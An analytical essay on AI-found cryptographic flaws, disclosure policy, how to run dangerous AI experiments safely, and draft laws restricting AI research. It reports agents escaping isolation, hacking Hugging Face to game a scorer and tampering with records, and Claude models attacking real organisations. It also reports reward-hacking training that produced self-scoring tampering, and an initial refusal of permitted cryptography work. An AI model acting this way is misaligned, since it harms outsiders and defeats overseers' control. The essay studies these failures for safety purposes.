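Cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks that Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and reduced the expected work of breaking its smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The other was on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published everything, including working code, in July. This was safe because nobody had deployed HAWK and the attack on weakened AES did not affect the full cipher. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in systems already in use.

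On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

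Two companies found the weaknesses independently, so attackers with similar models probably could too. That reduces the harm publication would do, but it also means the secret may not last. For now, few groups have such models, and a published method would be new to almost everyone else.

Even the announcement may help attackers a little. In the July work on AES, Claude at first refused to try because it judged an improvement impossible, and it made progress after a researcher pushed it to look for new ideas. Anyone running a similar search now knows that there is something to find and that they can leave out the post-quantum standards. By December 7 the *New York Times* had identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern, according to a timeline in the cryptographer Paul Grubbs's *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026).

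Using the findings would take a lot of computation. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computation. An ordinary criminal would therefore gain little from the methods at first, while a government with large data centres but no comparable model could gain a great deal. VandeHei also reports that some US intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

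Defenders are in an unusually good position because the replacement already exists and they can install it without knowing how the attack works. A bank only needs to know that it should switch, whereas a vendor patching ordinary software has to understand the flaw. Cryptographers who want to check that the replacement is sound would learn the most from the methods.

The switch will be slow, however. Anthropic and OpenAI know more than almost anybody about the danger, and they still expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move all their own systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the NSA had urged operators of national security systems on December 2 to speed up the same change. Switching also won't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and may decrypt later.

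Judged by these factors, the companies were right to announce the weaknesses and withhold the methods. But their reasons for withholding the methods will weaken as more systems switch, and they gave no date or condition for publishing them.

Partial disclosure also had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets, and that outsiders could not judge how serious the weaknesses were. Even with full details, such results can be hard to check. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that anyone can test an attack that runs in a few hours, like the one on HAWK, by seeing whether it recovers keys. A theoretical speedup like the one on AES needs expert study. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in a method that Claude had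 found in a week.

### Whether to keep safety results private

Some alignment researchers think that almost any insight about AI, not just attack methods, should stay among trusted colleagues, because far more people and money go into capability than into alignment. A result that helps both will probably help capability more. For example, research on supervising models whose work is too difficult for people to check can also help companies train better products.

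Other researchers answer that useful ideas are rare and hard to recognise. People who build leading models see far more suggestions than they can try, and they ignore most of those without strong experimental evidence. People who keep an untested insight secret may also overrate it, because nobody has shown them why it fails. Somebody also has to decide who counts as trusted, and it is hard to do that without favouring friends.

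This reply is convincing for vague ideas but not for a tested trick that makes training cheaper, because others could use the trick at once. The case for secrecy is strongest when a result is specific, works, and is easy to apply. A researcher who finds that a safety method fails usually has more reason to publish, since people may otherwise keep relying on it.

In cryptography the case for openness is older and stronger, because people trust a system after many experts have tried and failed to break it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that such testing makes cryptography stronger. Willison (2026) quoted Green in July as saying that it was an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing replacements for its old ones.

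Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't determine how soon researchers should publish the ones they have already found.

Grubbs is more worried about restrictions on the research itself. By December 8 Anthropic had forbidden customers to use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, and had added safeguards that block such work, even for customers in its verification programme for security work. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but acknowledged that they might block some legitimate mathematics and the design of new cryptography. The percentage isn't very reassuring, because cryptographers are such a small share of users that a rule could stop most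 of their work and still affect very few sessions.

Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but argues that engineers need these models to understand the weaknesses and design secure replacements. Grubbs also expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that universities and small firms won't get. Someone can consistently think that the companies should withhold the December methods for a while but let qualified outsiders use the models for defensive research.

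### Delay and trusted recipients

Researchers can also delay publication or tell a few people first. Anthropic did both with its November 2026 papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. It gave the results to several outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them two weeks later. The cryptographers released CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day, so people who read the alarming result could also read an independent assessment of it. The assessment explained that the new attack needed a large quantum computer and, against the current standards, vastly more computation than known attacks. It advised people to continue switching to those standards.

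Choosing recipients is harder when they have interests of their own. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks codes, so it might benefit from a weakness that stays unfixed elsewhere. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency disputes reports that it asked for a pause. Grubbs cites a Reuters report that the NSA was considering privileged access to such discoveries. Including independent cryptographers and other countries' defensive agencies would provide a useful check, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

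### How long a head start should last

Landolt and colleagues modelled early access as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond. An AI company chooses how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. Choosing zero weeks means an ordinary public release. The company can instead impose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the old model.

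Defenders and attackers then race over each software flaw. A defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it, and users take about nine more weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Each side tries one step a week. If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the average time for a whole sequence is the sum of these terms. Using the paper's estimates for two Claude models, and ignoring attacks copied from patches, the race over one flaw looks like this:

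| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Patch ships after | Attack is ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up the attacker more than the defender, so the attacker finishes first. The defender finishes first if given a head start with the model. This result depends on the estimates used. With the estimates for GPT-4o, an older and much weaker model, the defender would finish first even if both sides had it (about 35 weeks, against 39 for the attacker).

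The company's payoff is:

*U* = *u* − *cℓ*

Here *u* is the defenders' welfare, *c* is the cost to the company of each week's delay, and *ℓ* is the number of weeks the company keeps the model from attackers. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate release to 0.27. With one flaw, the best head start was about 12 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates at random, early access remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on the pair of successive models.

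To make the game solvable, Landolt and colleagues assume that each side can see the other's progress, that attackers care only about doing damage, and that there are at most three flaws and 48 weeks. Seeing an attacker's progress makes the defender stronger than in real life, while an attacker who ignores costs does more harm than a real one would. For the weekly probabilities, they used estimates that the language model GPT-5.1 made from benchmark results while playing five security experts.

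The cost of delay matters even more. They had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and picked one at which a limited head start was the best choice. If delay is costly enough, the company does better by releasing immediately. The model gives a reason to think a head start helps defenders, but its 168-day figure is not reliable enough to use for planning.

It also leaves out competition between companies. OpenAI announced Astra less than 24 weeks after Project Glasswing began. If OpenAI had immediately given everyone Astra's full hacking capabilities, attackers could have caught up with Anthropic's partners before the recommended head start ended.

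## When the experiment itself is dangerous

Companies decide who gets early access to a model after they have trained and tested it. Before then, there is generally little risk of misuse, since nobody outside the company can use the model. Accidents can still happen, because an agent that can break into other people's computers doesn't need an outside user to do it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, already partly recognises that a model can be dangerous before release. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also promises to reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. For models below Critical, the main checkpoint is release.

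### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers share models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws. A research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release did most of what followed.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, which is normal in this kind of evaluation, and its technical report on the incident describes the testing as routine. The agents got past the isolation and began coordinating with one another without permission. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where, according to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

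Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two organisations counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, of which 700 joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get past.

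OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The company noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, and connected the two on July 20.

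The best evidence against the old assumption comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read agents' written reasoning as they worked, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding a model in ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, so in this respect the model was more dangerous during testing than it would have been in a product.

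### Anthropic's judgement of its own tests

One incident shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but not how often this happens. Anthropic's records give a rough idea. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. That is one run in about 23,500, or 4.4 nines of safety per run. Even at that rate, Anthropic runs so many of these tests that its models got into three organisations before anyone noticed, though the rate might reassure a researcher planning a single run.

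Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

An outside partner had built all four evaluations. In each, Claude was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) attributes that case to an outside tester's misconfiguration too.

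In July Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had stated in their reasoning that everything they saw was part of a simulation, and Anthropic took them to believe this. In September it withdrew that judgement and called the conduct misaligned. It now identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

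Anthropic changed its mind after reading the models' reasoning more thoroughly, examining their internal activity and running experiments. In the experiments it restarted a model partway through an incident, often after editing what the model could see. The results differed by model:

- Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed. When researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
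- An unreleased research model had stopped by itself on recognising that its target was real. In most of the reruns it continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. The OpenAI agents behaved worse, because they worked together and, according to METR and Redwood, tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

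Anthropic has a conflict of interest in assessing its own models, but it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. Its September account is more believable than its first because it is less flattering and based on better evidence, though Anthropic has not yet studied the fourth incident in depth.

The two judgements call for different precautions. If the only problem was a misconfigured network, researchers need to check their networks. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and it is probably right, because the models used an open connection. But OpenAI had isolated its agents, and the agents found a flaw nobody knew about. Researchers therefore also need to know how a model is likely to behave if the isolation fails.

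### How OpenAI re-sorted its research

Right after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Some projects resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes first.

A second concern arose in early August, when Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Fortune's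 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored staff use of frontier models and large reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It ranked evaluations lower, but its new rules cover them too. OpenAI requires its strictest security for any work with Astra and for all research related to hacking. It also monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, even though monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computation as the work itself. It monitors any use of tools by Astra.

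Under the new rules, staff are also expected to pause the work after the most serious kind of alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, before the new rules, the evaluation kept running because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which makes sense because the company needs that research to judge whether its other research can continue. The work still had to meet the new security requirements. Exempting it would have been a mistake, since the July evaluation was itself safety research, meant to help OpenAI choose safeguards.

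Anthropic similarly re-sorted its work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in hacking evaluations and a pause of several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, but some training tasks were still awaiting human review. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither company stopped developing frontier models.

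### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI paused again after an agent in training got limited internet access on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

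In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, staff use and release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Before staff use the model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment and checks how easy its behaviour is to monitor, because the model will then be able to reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Release brings far more users, some of them malicious, so the company adds tests, including outside ones for its most capable models, and investigates misuse afterwards.

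OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls at the research stage. The models haven't finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than any customer would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. And training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody looks at individually. For these reasons, a model may be more dangerous before release than after.

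Having staff use a model is a useful test in itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, describes giving a few employees a model trained for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed, and it paused access. Those employees were also exposed to the failures, which is a reason to keep the group small at first.

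The weakness of these reviews is that OpenAI carries them out itself. An internal group advises on safeguards and a board committee provides oversight, but the *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject the group's advice.

### Four criteria for sorting experiments

The new rules imply that researchers should sort experiments by the model's capability, its access to tools and networks, any safeguards they have reduced, and their ability to stop the run, regardless of whether anyone plans to release the model.

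A model's capability depends partly on what the task asks it to do. OpenAI applies its strictest rules to all research on hacking, even with models weaker than Astra, because these tasks reward a model for getting round obstacles. Impossible tasks increase the danger. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution.

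When assessing access, researchers should include whatever the model could plausibly obtain, not just what they meant to give it. The Anthropic models had internet access by mistake, and the OpenAI models turned limited access into much more. A second, independent barrier helps in both cases.

Reducing safeguards makes an attack more likely, but a test with every safeguard on can't show what the model would do without them. Researchers who need that measurement should compensate with better containment. They can also keep the safeguards that don't affect the result, such as a monitor for actions outside the exercise.

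To stop a run, somebody has to notice the problem, recognise that it is serious, and have both the authority and the means to act. In June, OpenAI noticed a problem but didn't act. Its monitors worked quickly in September, but people took hours to respond. OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this only helps once someone has decided to stop the run.

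The criteria also affect one another. A more capable model is better at escaping its environment and may be harder to monitor. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Researchers therefore can't assume that a setup they approved for one model is safe for a more capable one.

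### Three experiments compared

Suppose three teams ask for approval. The first wants to train a small open model to lie about its instructions. This would be a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can study it. The second wants to study the internal workings of a model it has downloaded as the model processes a fixed set of sentences. The third wants to test how well a frontier model can break into computer networks.

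| | Small model organism | Interpretability on a downloaded model | Hacking evaluation of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Low | Low to high, depending on the model | Among the highest in existence, on a task that demands attacks |
| Tools and networks | None needed | None needed | A working computer and target machines |
| Reduced safeguards | Yes, on purpose | Usually irrelevant, since the model takes no actions | Yes, to measure full ability |
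| Stopping the run | One person can end it | One person can end it | Hard, with many long runs at once |
| Precautions | Ordinary care | Ordinary care | Strong isolation, live monitoring and review beforehand |

The model organism is a small model that can do little harm if it can only print text for researchers who expect it to lie, even though making a model worse on purpose sounds like the most alarming of the experiments. The rating would change if the team gave the model an email account or used a much more capable model.

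Interpretability on a downloaded model is safer still to carry out. Anyone can already get the weights, so the experiment gives nobody a new model. However, OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach the capabilities behind the July incident soon. An interpretability team that lets such a model act as an agent to study how it plans needs the precautions in the last column.

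The hacking evaluation scores badly on every criterion, but that isn't enough to rule it out, because a company that skips the test may release the model without knowing what it can do. OpenAI recognised the danger of Astra by running evaluations like this one. But before it starts, the team should have to show that the isolation works, that the instructions state which targets are allowed, and that someone who can end the run is watching. Anthropic now asks its outside testers for much the same, and wants the model to probe the isolation first, under close supervision and without internet access.

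All of this concerns only how the experiment is run. If the interpretability team discovers an easy way to remove a model's refusals, publishing the method could be much more dangerous than running the experiment that found it.

### Whether small models can replace large ones

Small models are much safer, so researchers should use them whenever they can, but a small model may not have the problem they want to study. In Anthropic's incidents, the models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours, and much of the misconduct was explaining away evidence as it accumulated. A model that loses track of a task after a few minutes can't show that behaviour, though it could still show something simpler, such as learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

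To find out whether cheating of this kind leads to worse behaviour, Anthropic trained a large model, from its Opus class, on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In later tests the model attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change.

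This experiment was dangerous by two of the four criteria, because Anthropic took a capable model and deliberately made it worse. But the model had no real tools during these tests. Another language model made up the result of every action, so the model could not attack a real company. Simulating the tools is a good way to study a large model at much lower risk.

It also makes the results harder to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. In a real network they might be more careful, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world. Findings can therefore fail to carry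 over even between two tests of the same model, and it is more doubtful still whether they carry over between models of different sizes.

A sensible compromise is to test ideas on small models first and use large models only to check the most promising results. Suppose a team has 20 ideas for making models more honest, and each test on a frontier model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident. Testing all 20 on the frontier model would cause 0.02 accidents on average. Trying them on a small model first and testing only the best two on the frontier model would cause 0.002. But if results on the small model didn't predict results on the frontier model, the idea that works best on the frontier model would have only a 10% chance of being among the two. The benefit depends on how well results carry over, which the team can learn only by sometimes also testing a few of the rejected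 ideas on the frontier model.

Small models are most useful when they show a fault. If training on dishonest examples makes a small model lie in unrelated situations, researchers have learned that this can happen and can look for the cause using little compute. If the small model stays honest, it may just be too weak to generalise in that way, so researchers still don't know what a frontier model would do.

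## Laws and treaty drafts that separate permitted from forbidden research

Lawmakers can't weigh the details of thousands of teams' experiments the way each team can for its own, so they need a rule that researchers can apply beforehand and inspectors can check. The rule could be based on how much computation the work uses, its topic, the traits of the system it produces, or its purpose or stage.

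Three texts use different criteria to separate permitted from forbidden research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would limit both computation and research topics. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill, would decide what is forbidden by a system's traits. The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, exempts some work because of its purpose or stage.

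Two hypothetical projects show how the rules differ. In the first, a student runs afternoon-long experiments on eight AI chips and finds a method that cuts the cost of training general-purpose models to a tenth. In the second, a group of hospitals uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model whose only function is to find tumours in scans.

| Line drawn by | Cheaper training method | Large medical model |
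|---|---|---|
| Computation | Allowed, with no report | Banned without special permission |
| Topic | Restricted | Allowed |
| Traits | Probably missed | Probably allowed |
| Purpose or stage | Exempt | Exempt until doctors use it |

The student's experiments endanger nobody while they run, but the method would help anyone who wants to build a more capable model. The medical model is very large but has no obvious dangerous use. A good rule would require close review of the student's project and leave the medical model alone, and only the topic rule does both.

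### Counting computation

MIRI's draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. People could go on using existing models, but the treaty would limit new training:

- Below 10²² FLOP, nobody has to report anything.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must first hand over their code, give supervised access to their data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They may use only methods on an approved list.
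- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. For further training of models that predate the treaty, the ban starts at 10²³.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the draft limits computation, a rough substitute that developers can estimate in advance. The draft also treats anyone who exceeds the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their intentions.

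Inspectors can't watch every computer, so the draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares that to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

The number 16 comes from how long an illegal training run would take. Using eight-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume that training achieves half of that:

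16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At this speed, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could secretly pass the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. The 10²³ FLOP limit on further training of older models would take only 73 days to reach. That limit is a weak point, because anyone can download the weights of many capable older models.

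The student's experiments use about 10²⁰ FLOP each, so the computation rule does not apply to them. The hospitals, however, have double the legal maximum. The draft lets the coalition's technical body exempt medical technology and other activities it considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the United States or China could veto an exemption, even for a European hospital. The drafters also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should exclude obviously safe systems such as image recognition, a change that might exempt the hospitals altogether.

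### What happens when training gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold every year. If that continues, after *t* years a developer can match today's 10²⁴-FLOP model with:

*C* = 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
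| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After three years, a developer needs only 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to do what took 10²⁴ at the start, and a secret run takes less than a month. Shortly after the fourth year, the compute needed falls below 10²² FLOP, so the developer no longer has to report the run.

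A single idea can also bring a large jump in progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of average progress. The student's tenfold reduction would equal slightly more than two years of average progress. Once other people learned the method, it would cut the time for a secret run from two years to 73 days.

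The coalition could respond by lowering its limits. The head of its technical body could do so immediately for 30 days, and for longer if both governments approved. But to keep up with three years of progress, it would have to divide every limit by 27. The largest unmonitored cluster would then have about 0.6 times the capacity of one H100. MIRI says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so inspectors would have to keep track of anybody who owned a handful of ordinary PCs, and after five years even one PC would be over the limit.

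The drafters restrict research as well as training mainly because a computation limit can hold for decades only if algorithms stop improving or governments are willing to monitor home computers. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Restricting topics

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists these subjects:

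- methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to develop
- training spread over many places so that it escapes monitoring, or designed to get round the computation limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft permits and encourages work on specific applications, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive ability. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. The medical model easily qualifies, but if the hospitals' engineers had to invent a better general training method to build it, that method would be restricted. A run of that size could use only approved methods, so inspectors would have a chance to notice the new one.

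A research division within the coalition's technical body would sort restricted work into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research if they made it available for review. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, supervising, teaching or publishing "banned" research. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundaries. The student's method is clearly restricted, but the draft doesn't settle which class it belongs to.

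The rule judges a project by its likely effect on capability, so calling something safety research doesn't exempt it. If RLHF were new today, it might well be restricted. This fits the concern that safety research can also advance capabilities. But safety researchers would need permission to pursue some of their most productive ideas during a pause meant to give them time to make AI safe.

Researchers often can't tell in advance whether a project falls under the rule. The student may have been testing twenty small changes and expected none of them to matter. The draft allows for this by requiring each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. But it gives no figure for what counts as a "dramatic" saving. The subjects listed in the articles concern how models are trained, while the commentary says that the ban should extend to algorithms for running them.

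### Checking what researchers are working on

A new algorithm is easier to hide than a data centre with 100,000 chips, so Article IX relies on knowing who the researchers are. Each country would assign an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the restrictions to them and punish violations. Internationally, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted subjects, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. The draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

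Whether this could work depends on how many people inspectors would have to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. Governments could plausibly track these company staff. The student probably belongs to the conference attendees or the people who know the basics, and the drafters admit that a few people using ordinary hardware might go unnoticed.

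Approved methods provide a second check, because inspectors who find an unfamiliar technique in a monitored training run have evidence that somebody did restricted research, wherever it took place. Inspectors would catch the student's method if a company used it openly at medium scale, but not if somebody used it secretly on 16 chips.

The topic rule is therefore the best of the four at identifying the right research, but it is among the hardest to enforce. The computation rule is easier to enforce but less accurate, so the drafters have good reason to combine the two.

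### Banning systems by their traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. A one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first is much broader than MIRI's definition, because a system only has to equal people and needn't be able to do anything catastrophic.

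The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

The bill's most important provision for present research covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines these as traits that could lead to superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*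 (2026) adds the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw models people already use. The best evidence for this objection comes from the bill's sponsors, who said when they announced it that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The bill covers automating research as well as "greatly" accelerating it, so it could apply to current models even if they don't speed up research enough to count. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

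The objection is persuasive about the wording, but it doesn't show that the sponsors made a mistake, because they think existing models are already dangerous and want to stop companies from advancing them. However, their summary describes the new department supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that some existing systems could stay in use after changes. A ban on possession fits badly with that, and it could criminalize people who have downloaded capable open models.

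If taken literally, the list also covers some safe research, such as training a small model organism to lie. A model's ability to deceive is little evidence of how capable it is overall or what systems it can access.

The rule probably doesn't cover the student's work, because a training method is not a system and the small models used to test it have none of the listed traits. The rule becomes relevant only when somebody uses the method to build something more capable. The tumour model doesn't have the traits either, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The ban might still cover a toxicity predictor used in drug discovery, because of the predictor's link to chemical weapons.

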